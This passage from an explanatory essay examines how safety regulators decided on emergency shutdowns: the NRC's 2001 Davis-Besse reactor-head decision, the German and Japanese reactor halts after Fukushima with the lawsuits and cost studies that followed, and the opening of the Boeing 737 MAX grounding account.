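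Engineers had known since the late 1980s that nozzles could crack along their length. These cracks usually just leak, and the NRC did not consider them an immediate danger. A crack around the nozzle is more dangerous, because the pressure inside the reactor could snap the nozzle off and blow it out of the head, letting cooling water escape through the hole.

In February 2001 the owner of Oconee 3 in South Carolina found cracks running about 165 degrees, almost halfway, around two nozzles. Ultrasonic tests had picked up both cracks, but the owner had misinterpreted the results as harmless, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 2001-01* (2001). The only outward sign of the cracks was small deposits of boric acid, less than a cubic inch, where the nozzles left the head.

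The NRC sent the bulletin on 3 August to the owners of all 69 operating reactors of this general type. Five of the reactors already had cracked nozzles, and seven others had run for long enough, at high enough temperatures, to be at high risk. The NRC wanted these 12 inspected by 31 December 2001, which meant shutting them down. An owner that wanted more time had to explain why its reactor would still meet the safety rules.

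### How the NRC settled on 16 February

By 1 November the owners of ten of the 12 reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so by the deadline. The other two reactors were Davis-Besse and one unit at Donald C. Cook. The NRC gave the Cook unit until 19 January because it had already spent part of the year shut down.

FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling on 30 March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra outage would be expensive, could affect the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio and would expose inspectors to more radiation. It also relied on its inspections of the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000. These had missed four, 19 and 24 nozzles, according to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a critique published by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group. FirstEnergy said boric acid from other leaks had hidden those nozzles.

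The NRC's staff were not persuaded. Davis-Besse was one of seven operating reactors designed by Babcock and Wilcox, and the other six all had cracks. On 16 November Samuel Collins, the director of reactor regulation, sent his superiors a draft order that would have shut Davis-Besse down by 31 December and kept it shut until FirstEnergy had inspected the nozzles. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection, and the commissioners received the draft on 21 November.

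The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not a few days later, and the staff could not say. The NRC's inspector general found that the staff had picked the date to give owners time to book scarce inspection equipment (*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, 2002). The draft order included a better answer, that nobody could be sure the plant was safe on any date without inspecting it, but this would also have counted against letting the plant run until 31 December.

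On about 27 November an NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary. The company offered to:

- shut down by 16 February, the earliest date by which it could get new fuel
- lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605°F to 598°F, to slow the cracking
- postpone maintenance on backup safety systems, so that they would be available in an accident
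- assign an operator to switch the emergency pumps to a new water supply if the first ran out.

An NRC engineer had calculated that the lower temperature would reduce a crack's growth over two months by less than two degrees of the nozzle's circumference. After accepting the offer, the NRC also learned that the "dedicated" operator would still have other duties. One official told the GAO, which reviewed the case in 2004, that the measures were "window dressing".

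After a public meeting on 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met privately and voted twice. In the first vote, three people wanted to issue the order rather than accept FirstEnergy's offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would break off, or something equally serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely. Collins checked with the three dissenters, who did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and then accepted the offer.

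It was much easier to answer yes to the question in the second vote. The draft order concerned whether the NRC had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, and a person can lack that assurance but still think an accident in the next seven weeks is unlikely.

FirstEnergy would probably not have resisted a December shutdown. The company's president told the inspector general that he had promised Collins to stop the plant voluntarily if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. Collins confirmed that the company had made this offer.

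### What the risk estimate showed

The NRC estimated that the chance of a cracked nozzle breaking and causing a loss of coolant was about 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would go on to damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year, which roughly doubled the plant's existing risk. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC put the added risk at 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks' share of the annual figure would be nearer 1 in 140,000.)

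The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so the staff borrowed its guidance on changes to licences. By those standards the risk was too high:

| Added risk of core damage | NRC's estimate | Level the NRC would normally refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Per year | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 100,000 or more |
| Over the seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 | More than 1 in 2 million |

The yearly risk limit applied to lasting changes at a plant, and the lower one applied to temporary relaxations of its operating limits. NRC officials told the GAO that the risk at Davis-Besse was acceptable because it was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. The borrowed guidance set five safety principles, and the staff's own briefing after the decision indicated that Davis-Besse did not clearly meet four of them.

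More basically, the GAO's consultants objected that the NRC had not worked out how uncertain its estimate was. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* quotes the staff's briefing slides, which put the added yearly risk between about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 7,700. The low end was just too high for routine approval, though the NRC could still have approved a risk that size after further analysis. The high end was more than ten times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse approval, so the calculation could not settle the argument. One official told the GAO that he had ignored the estimate entirely, while others said they had largely relied on it.

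### The hole in the reactor head

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, which was less serious than the NRC's staff had expected. Only one crack ran around a nozzle. It was just over an inch long and did not go all the way through the wall.

In March, during the repairs, workers found that acid had eaten a cavity about five inches long and up to five inches wide beside one nozzle. The cavity went through the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, at most three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the core would probably not have melted unless the emergency cooling had also failed.

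In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted two to 13 months after 16 February 2002, though it called the figure very uncertain. On the lower estimate, FirstEnergy's original plan to run until 30 March would have left a margin of little more than two weeks.

The corrosion went unnoticed for at least four years, although it left many signs. Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose to between two and four times its old level, but remained well below the NRC's limit. Between late 1998 and May 2001 workers had to clean boric acid off the containment building's air coolers 28 times, which they had seldom needed to do before. Rust also clogged the filters on radiation monitors. In 2000 a FirstEnergy employee apparently showed one of the NRC's inspectors at the plant a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector did not remember the report, but said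 he would not have thought the deposits important at the time. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that it had recognised each of these problems but not their "collective significance", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### Cost, proof and hindsight

The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was largely meant to save FirstEnergy money. Nine days later the NRC's chairman, Meserve, replied on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003), he called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He accepted part of the fifth, agreeing that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering.

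Meserve argued that the NRC considered cost only after its experts had unanimously agreed that the delay raised no significant safety concern. He was referring to the second vote and did not mention the first. The staff told the inspector general that they had considered cost both when they chose the December deadline and when they extended it. One manager wrote in an e-mail that shutting a plant down and making it wait a month for inspection equipment would be "clearly punitive". The GAO found no records that could confirm or refute the inspector general's conclusion. Cost clearly affected the dates, but there is little evidence that the staff knowingly accepted a serious danger to save FirstEnergy money.

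The inspector general also found that the NRC staff seemed to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem before shutting down a plant. Many told him they were unwilling to act without proof of a violation. That standard was impossible to meet at Davis-Besse, because nobody could confirm a leaking nozzle without shutting down the reactor to look. It was also far stricter than the law, which lets the NRC order an immediate shutdown on adequate evidence.

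Meserve replied that the staff would have needed proof of a leak only to accuse FirstEnergy of breaking its operating limits. As he pointed out, the draft order relied instead on a lack of reasonable assurance. But Collins, who had sent the draft, told the inspector general that he had lacked a regulatory basis for issuing the order. Meserve said no senior official remembered Collins raising this doubt. The GAO agreed with the inspector general that the NRC had set the standard of evidence unrealistically high.

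The staff did not know about the hole in November 2001, and Meserve's best argument was that judging their decision on the cracks by what workers found the following March was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". An NRC official made a similar argument in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), adding that the agency would have shut the plant immediately had it known about the hole. The staff's prediction about the cracks was correct. Even the GAO, which thought the NRC's process lacked credibility, did "not necessarily question the decision the agency made".

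The hole therefore does not show that the staff were wrong about the nozzles. The order would have revealed the hole about seven weeks sooner, too late to prevent the damage. The lining held until February, but this does not show that the delay was safe, because the staff's calculation had left out the hole, the most dangerous thing wrong with the reactor.

The hindsight defence is also much weaker for the NRC's work before 2001. Two plants had found significant corrosion on their reactor heads in 1987, and a later industry study concluded that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to four inches of steel a year. An internal NRC memo of December 1994 noted that a cracked nozzle could leak acid onto the head, but concluded that cracking was not a short-term concern because the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure. By 2001 the staff were assuming that leaking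 water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. The GAO's consultants thought the staff should have known this was wrong.

### The penalties and LIC-504

The NRC let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004. By then the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, and the company had replaced the reactor head and the plant's managers. It also had to commission an independent review of the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

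Investigators also found that FirstEnergy had misled the NRC. The company recorded that workers had cleaned the head in 2000, but they had left boric acid on it because the restart schedule did not allow enough time. In letters in the autumn of 2001, the company overstated how thoroughly it had inspected the nozzles and played down how much the deposits and the narrow access openings had blocked the view. The NRC might well have rejected the delay if it had known this, so FirstEnergy is partly to blame for the poorly informed decision.

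In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that the government could prove company employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Together the two penalties came to about 5 per cent of what the outage cost. The NRC also banned David Geisen, a former engineering manager at the plant, from nuclear work for five years. Juries later convicted Geisen and another engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, of misleading the agency.

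The GAO had recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a reactor, covering which factors to consider, how to weigh each one and how to judge the evidence. The NRC replied that it already had enough guidance, and complained in a letter (NRC, 2004) that the GAO's draft report was unbalanced. By September 2005, however, the NRC had a written procedure for urgent safety decisions, LIC-504, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2005). It sets out how staff and managers should evaluate a newly discovered risk and communicate their decision. In 2021 the NRC used it to consider whether violent electrical faults at reactors called for prompt action.

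## 2011 onward: political shutdowns in Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactors lost the electricity that ran their cooling systems, and three of them melted down. About 160,000 people fled. Within a week German authorities had ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to stay off for three months, and none of them ran again. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped.

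Germany and Japan stopped reactors of several designs because the Fukushima accident had changed how much risk people would accept. Nobody had found a new defect in the German reactors or in most of the Japanese ones. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the United States had mainly held back new plants and reactors of the same make as the damaged one.

### Seven days in March

Before the Fukushima accident, Germany had decided to give up nuclear power and then postponed its exit. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, based on a 32-year working life, and required it to close once it had produced that amount. In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition raised the amounts, extending the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. When the accident happened three months later, Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, was about to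 hold an election.

On 14 March Merkel announced a safety review of all 17 German reactors and a suspension of the extension. The next day, she and the premiers of the five states with reactors announced that the seven oldest would shut down during the review. An eighth, Krümmel near Hamburg, was already out of service and stayed off. Politicians called these measures a moratorium.

State ministries supervise German reactors on the federal government's behalf, so the shutdown orders had to come from them. *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*, a paper by the constitutional lawyer Wieland, recounts how the federal environment minister told state officials on 15 March to issue the orders. The officials insisted that his ministry also supply the reasons, which it did the next day. On 18 March, Hesse's environment ministry copied most of those reasons into its orders to RWE, the utility that ran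 the two Biblis reactors. RWE had to shut down Biblis A and keep Biblis B, which was already down for an overhaul, offline.

The orders relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a supervising ministry act against a condition that breaks the law, or one in which radiation could endanger life, health or property. The measures it lists include temporary shutdown. Hesse claimed a "suspicion of danger" and did not accuse RWE of breaking any rule. It argued that in nuclear law such a suspicion exists whenever reasonable uncertainty makes it impossible to rule out harm completely. On that reading, a ministry could shut any reactor at any time, because no reactor is free of risk.

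The other half of the moratorium, suspending the lifetime extension, had a different legal problem: the cabinet could not do it on its own without breaching the constitution, the German parliament's research service concluded (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2011). Parliament had passed the extension as a law, so only parliament could undo it.

All the companies obeyed, and only RWE sued. E.ON and Vattenfall doubted that the orders were legal but chose not to contest them, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. EnBW, the fourth operator, did not contest them either. The state of Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens led the government after the March election, owned 45 per cent of it. The federal environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, welcomed E.ON's restraint, saying "It is society and, in the end, parliament that decides," Breitenbach and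 Mara reported for the broadcaster DW.

RWE filed its suit on 1 April but did not restart Biblis A, though it probably could have. Hesse had not made its order immediately enforceable, and under German administrative law a challenge normally suspends such an order until the court rules. (An American reactor owner has no such option against an immediately effective NRC order.) RWE presumably saw little point in running the reactor for a few more weeks against the wishes of the federal government, its own regulator and much of the public.

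### What the engineers and the ethics commission advised

The government took advice from two bodies during the three months. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of 12 nuclear experts, reviewed the plants. A new ethics commission, with members from the churches, politics and science, considered whether Germany should keep using nuclear power at all. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) later quoted both reports in its judgment on the phase-out, *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016).

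The Reactor Safety Commission reported on 16 May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima Daiichi. It considered a tsunami of that kind practically impossible in Germany. Fukushima's defences had been too low for a tsunami that, according to published evidence, might occur about once in 1,000 years. All the German designs allowed for natural events that rare. German plants also had more emergency generators, at least two of them protected against external events, and at least one extra protected power supply.

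The Reactor Safety Commission found no consistent pattern by age, design or generation, which weakened the case for singling out the seven oldest reactors. Its 116-page report did not recommend whether to close those seven for good, according to *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt*, a note from the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). But the review was quick and relied heavily on the industry. Operators checked their own plants, and the commission then assessed the results using documents from state regulators and outside experts, according to a later report by the federal environment ministry (BMUV).

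On 30 May the ethics commission recommended ending nuclear power within a decade. It did not dispute the engineers' findings. It believed that Fukushima had not changed the risks, but that more people now understood a large accident could happen. The commission argued that Germany should not keep accepting this risk when it could generate electricity more safely from wind, sun and water, and use electricity more efficiently.

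The ethics commission also thought Germany could permanently do without the 8.5 gigawatts from the eight idle reactors, since it was already managing without them. The commission was treating a halt meant to allow a safety review as evidence that the reactors were unnecessary. That evidence covered only about ten weeks in spring, and the commission warned that other plants would have to meet peak demand in summer and winter.

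The governing parties presented a bill on 6 June, parliament held its final debate on 30 June, and the law took effect on 6 August. The law cancelled the 2010 extension and immediately withdrew the eight reactors' right to produce electricity. Of the other nine, one each had to close by the end of 2015, 2017 and 2019, three by the end of 2021, and the last three by the end of 2022. The government let the last three run until April 2023 because of the energy shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

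### Why the Biblis orders were unlawful

In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the Biblis orders had been unlawful. The ministry had not given RWE a hearing, claiming that none was needed because RWE already knew the main points and had commented on them in the media.

The judges rejected the ministry's reasons too. The ministry had cited events in Japan and the need to reassess risk, but it had no concrete evidence that anything had changed at Biblis since it licensed the reactors. Instead of using its own judgment, it had referred to the decision of the federal government and the state premiers, who had no authority to order a shutdown. It also had not considered whether a shutdown was necessary or proportionate. In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to hear Hesse's appeal.

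Hesse's parliament later investigated how the state's ministry had come to issue the orders. *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016) records that the ministry's specialists had raised legal doubts before the orders went out, and that the ministry added no technical safety reasons of its own. Wieland thinks the faults were so obvious that only politics can explain them.

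RWE said it had lost more than €1 billion in 2011 from the shutdown of Biblis. Most of that loss must have come from the August law, because the orders, which expired on 18 June, took away much less operating time than the law did. Biblis A lost about three months of operation under the orders, since it was due to stop for a long overhaul on 17 June anyway. Biblis B lost about four weeks, since its overhaul was due to last until 22 May.

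EnBW, which had not gone to court in 2011, later claimed damages too. A court in Bonn rejected the claim in April 2016 because the company had not immediately used every legal means to prevent the loss, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016). The judge noted that EnBW had doubted the moratorium's legality. The ruling gives companies a reason to challenge a halt they think may be illegal, since they may lose their right to compensation if they cooperate.

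### Why the phase-out law mostly survived

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall also challenged the phase-out law itself. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law, even though it accepted that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the dangers of German reactors.

The court reasoned that whether to allow a high-risk technology is primarily a political decision, and that parliament may make it depend on whether society accepts the technology. Nuclear accidents are extremely unlikely but can do enormous damage, and no calculation can determine how much of that risk a country should tolerate. Parliament could therefore respond to an event that only made the public more aware or more afraid of the risk. In 1983, the US Supreme Court had ruled on a narrower point, that one environmental law did not require the NRC to consider neighbours'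 fear.

The judges also held that a serious restriction of someone's rights needs weighty reasons, based on dangers that people can realistically recognise, not on fear alone. A wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden policy change that destroys the value of protected investments. They found the reasons weighty enough in this case because closing the reactors 12 years earlier than planned would greatly reduce the total risk.

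The Hessian ministry and the German parliament both relied on the Fukushima accident, and neither had evidence of a new danger in Germany. The ministry lost because section 19(3) allowed it to act only if there was a danger, or at least a well-founded suspicion of one, at the specific reactor. Parliament could change how much risk the law allowed. The government might have avoided the defeat over Biblis by asking parliament for a short emergency law in March, though that would have taken longer than three days.

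There was a stronger technical argument for the shutdowns. Wieland, who defends the phase-out law, points out that many German reactors were not designed to survive the deliberate crash of a large aircraft. This was a latent hazard at identifiable plants, and a ministry could have asked each owner about it. But the hazard had nothing to do with Fukushima, and the authorities already knew about it when they extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

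### The compensation

The companies did not get compensation for losing the 12-year extension. The court gave the extension little protection because it was a recent political gift that the companies had done nothing to earn. They were entitled to compensation on two narrower points:

- **Unused 2002 allowances.** RWE and Vattenfall could not use up the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them before their reactors had to close. By the court's figures, each would lose at least four years' output from one nuclear plant.
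- **Wasted investments.** Some companies might have spent money on their plants between 8 December 2010, when parliament granted the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry sent its letter on the moratorium. They had been entitled to rely on a law that parliament had just passed, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), a press release, explains.

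RWE said the ruling would not affect Germany's exit from nuclear power, according to Clean Energy Wire (2016). The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to fix the two defects. Parliament passed a law that July, but in 2020 the court found that the law had never entered into force and that parliament still owed the companies a remedy. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) summarises the order. In 2021, ten years after the moratorium, the government settled with the four companies for about €2.4 billion.

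### The request to Hamaoka

Japan's government had a better technical reason to worry about the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres south-west of Tokyo. Seismologists expect a very large earthquake in that area from the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone. On 6 May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, to stop all the reactors there until it had built better tsunami defences. He cited an official estimate of an 87 per cent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the region within 30 years.

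Kan acknowledged that he had no legal power to order the shutdown, and the regulator had not found that Hamaoka had broken any rule. Chubu's board took three days to agree, and the last running reactor stopped on 14 May. If Chubu had refused, it would have had to run its only nuclear plant against the government's publicly stated wishes, while needing that government's approval for almost everything it did there.

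The plant did not restart after Chubu built the sea wall Kan had asked for, because by then Japan had a new regulator and new rules. It is still shut more than 15 years later.

### Reactors that stopped for inspection and stayed off

Most other Japanese reactors stopped without any request. Japanese law required each reactor to shut down for a routine inspection at least every 13 months. By custom, the owner then sought the agreement of the local mayor and the prefecture's governor before restarting it. After Fukushima, the inspections continued but the owners did not get that agreement. The last running reactor, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012.

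A national halt was much easier in Japan than in Germany because nobody had to prove that a running reactor was dangerous. Reactors stopped for routine inspections, and their owners then had to persuade others to let them restart. At Millstone and Salem, the NRC had likewise been much more willing to keep a reactor shut than to shut one down.

In July 2011 Kan's government tried to use stress tests to let reactors restart. Owners calculated how large an earthquake or tsunami a reactor could survive, and how long it could last without power or cooling, before its fuel was damaged. A first round covered reactors that had finished their inspections, and a second was to cover all reactors. The tests measured safety margins but set no passing level, so politicians still had to decide which reactors could restart. Only two, Ohi 3 and 4, restarted under this process, in July 2012. They stopped for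 inspection in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

In September 2012 Japan replaced its old regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Its new rules took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Owners had to recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami their plants might face, add backup power and cooling, and later build a separate control centre from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. In August 2015 Sendai 1, in the south-west, became the first reactor to restart under these rules.

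The rules finally gave owners definite conditions for restarting reactors, and the NRA enforced them. In March 2020 Sendai 1 had to shut down again because its owner had not finished the anti-terrorism centre on time. In 2024 the NRA refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The review that followed the Fukushima accident thus led to a decision on a hazard unrelated to the accident.

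### Governors and judges

Nuclear law did not require the governor's consent to restart a reactor, but no utility was willing to restart one without it, even after meeting the NRA's rules. A governor answers to voters who live near the plant and can demand better evacuation plans, which the NRA does not review. But a governor can also delay a restart indefinitely without giving a technical reason, which leaves the utility with no decision to challenge in court.

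In March 2016, residents won an injunction from a district court in Otsu ordering Kansai Electric to stop Takahama 3 and 4, which had passed the NRA's review. Unit 3 was running, and the company shut it down the next day. This was the first time a Japanese court had stopped an operating reactor by injunction. The judge held that the company had not adequately explained why the plant was safe, particularly against earthquakes. A higher court lifted the injunction a year later, and Kansai Electric restarted both reactors.

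The Hiroshima High Court twice barred Ikata 3, a reactor on the island of Shikoku, from running, and twice lifted the ban. It imposed the first ban in December 2017 because an extreme eruption of Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away, might reach the site. Other judges of the same court lifted that ban in September 2018. The court imposed the second in January 2020, citing a possible nearby fault as well as the volcano, and lifted it in March 2021. The reactor was already shut down for inspection when the court imposed each ban.

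These judges were not experts, and they disagreed on the same evidence. Much depended on who they thought had the burden of proof. A judge who thought the company had to demonstrate safety could find gaps in any application, while one who deferred to the NRA would step in only if the regulator had made a clear mistake.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Hamaoka in 2026

By June 2026, only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted (Yamaguchi 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, Associated Press). Owners have permanently closed about 20 of the others. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to restart more reactors, and a global oil crisis has strengthened her case.

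The fifteenth, Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, restarted in January 2026. TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi, owns the plant. The NRA had approved the design in 2017 but barred TEPCO from running the plant between 2021 and 2023 for serious security failures, and the governor did not consent until late 2025. Unit 7 will be delayed by more than a year because TEPCO is behind schedule with its anti-terrorism centre, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). Space for used fuel is also limited, and Unit 6's pool was 88 per cent full in June.

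Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart Units 3 and 4 at Hamaoka. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the site might suffer. The company told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and picked the set closest to the average as representative.

Employees instead chose the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look average. With enough simulations to choose from, this method can make a mild earthquake seem typical, so the plant needs less strengthening. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee lacked the records to judge the other 17.

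The committee also found that staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September 2026, and the company withdrew both applications. It has since submitted an improvement plan (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). According to a Chinese news agency (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026), Japanese media reported on 1 December that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. The agency reported that a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

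The manipulation weakens the argument that Kan should have trusted Chubu's assurances, because earthquakes were the reason for his request and the company later misled the regulator about that danger. Kan could not have known about the manipulation, and it does not prove that an earthquake would have wrecked Hamaoka in 2011. The long halt also increased the temptation to cheat, because Chubu had no other nuclear plant and could not earn anything from Hamaoka until the NRA accepted its figures.

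### The case for the shutdowns

Supporters of the shutdowns argued that experts had wrongly considered an accident like Fukushima too unlikely to plan for in a rich country with long experience of nuclear power. They did not generally claim that another reactor was about to fail. But if experts had been wrong about Fukushima, people had reason to doubt similar assurances about other plants, even when engineers could not name a fault. A pause would allow time to check those plants before another accident.

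They also thought that the size of the possible harm mattered more than its probability. A nuclear accident can empty a region for decades, whereas a coal plant does its damage steadily. Kan feared that an accident at Hamaoka could cut the main road and rail links between Tokyo and Osaka. The German ethics commission added that Germany had other energy sources, so it could give up nuclear power without going without electricity.

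The argument for a pause to check fits Japan much better than Germany. Japan had a discredited regulator, a severe earthquake risk and no settled rules for an accident of this kind, and it needed time to reform the regulator and settle the rules. Germany finished its check within two months and found its plants better protected than Fukushima's, but still closed eight of them. The argument about alternatives can justify the closures only if what replaced the reactors was safer.

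### What the shutdowns cost in money and lives

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records from German power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the closed reactors had still been available, and how costs, pollution and deaths would have differed. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper put the cost of the phase-out to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gives 1,100 extra deaths a year.

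*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), the published version, lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it still from air pollution. Even the low figure for a single year is more than the €2.4 billion the companies eventually received in total. The victims' families could not sue for their losses as the companies could, because nobody can tell which deaths the extra coal smoke caused.

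The totals are uncertain, partly because the deaths were estimated with a model rather than counted. The money figure also depends on the value the economists put on a life, which works out at $7.6 million or more per death in the 2019 version. The comparison assumes that Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. If the phase-out made Germany build them sooner, as its supporters maintain, the true cost was lower. Germany could also have closed coal plants first, but that is an objection to its policy and does not make the estimate wrong.

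The hardest benefit to value is the reduced risk of a severe accident. If such an accident would cost €300 billion, a phase-out costing €3 billion a year would have to reduce the annual chance of one by 1 in 100 to break even. Davis-Besse's estimated risk of core damage, leaving aside its cracked nozzles, was about 1 in 18,500 a year. At that rate, the chance of core damage at any of Germany's 17 reactors would have been about 1 in 1,100 a year, and core damage does not always cause a disaster outside the plant. Jarvis and colleagues therefore conclude that politicians would have had to greatly overestimate the danger to think the phase-out worthwhile. A supporter could reply that Fukushima had just discredited such estimates, but the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the phase-out to break even.

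*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined the effect of higher electricity prices on deaths in Japan. Utilities replaced nuclear power with expensive imported fuel and raised their prices, by more in some regions than in others. People then used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather, apparently because they heated their homes less. The study attributed about 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, slightly more than the 1,232 it attributed to the accident itself. Nearly all of the deaths from the accident were caused by the evacuation, not radiation.

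The link between high prices and deaths in cold weather is plausible, and *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), the later version of the study, still finds it. Its abstract leaves out the comparison with the accident's death toll. The government was also urging people to save electricity, so some may have turned down the heating for that reason rather than because of high prices. Oil and gas prices and a weaker yen also pushed up bills, and the study has to separate their effects from that of losing nuclear power.

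The comparison in the 2019 version was also the wrong way to judge the decision. The deaths from Fukushima had already happened, and no decision about other reactors could have prevented them. The relevant comparison is with the accidents Japan might have had by running its other reactors under the old rules, and nobody knows how many people those would have killed. The cold-weather deaths are a stronger argument against the length of the halt than against starting it. Cheaper electricity for poorer households could have prevented some of them while the reactors stayed shut.

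## October 2018 to March 2019: how the Boeing 737 MAX came to be grounded

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA found a dangerous fault in the MAX but let it keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had stopped flying it. German ministries had acted sooner in 2011, when they shut down reactors in which nobody had found a new defect.

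### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The MAX was an updated 737 with larger engines, which made the nose tend to pitch up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing countered the tendency with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots, but only when they were flying by hand with the flaps up.

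Boeing's slides for an internal safety review in November 2018, reprinted in a hearing record from the House Transportation Committee (2020), explain how one bad sensor could make MCAS dangerous:

1. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, nothing checked it against the other.
2. MCAS then moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
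3. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column. But five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again if the reading was still high.
4. If the pilots undid less than MCAS had done each time, the stabiliser moved further and further. Eventually they could not hold the nose up even by pulling the column all the way back.

Pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but MCAS bypassed that safeguard. To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

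Boeing had designed MCAS for steep turns, then extended it during flight tests to slow, level flight close to a stall. Boeing's hazard assessment still listed the earlier limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The company also failed to send the FAA the certification documents about the changes, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), an aviation news report on the transport department's inspector general.

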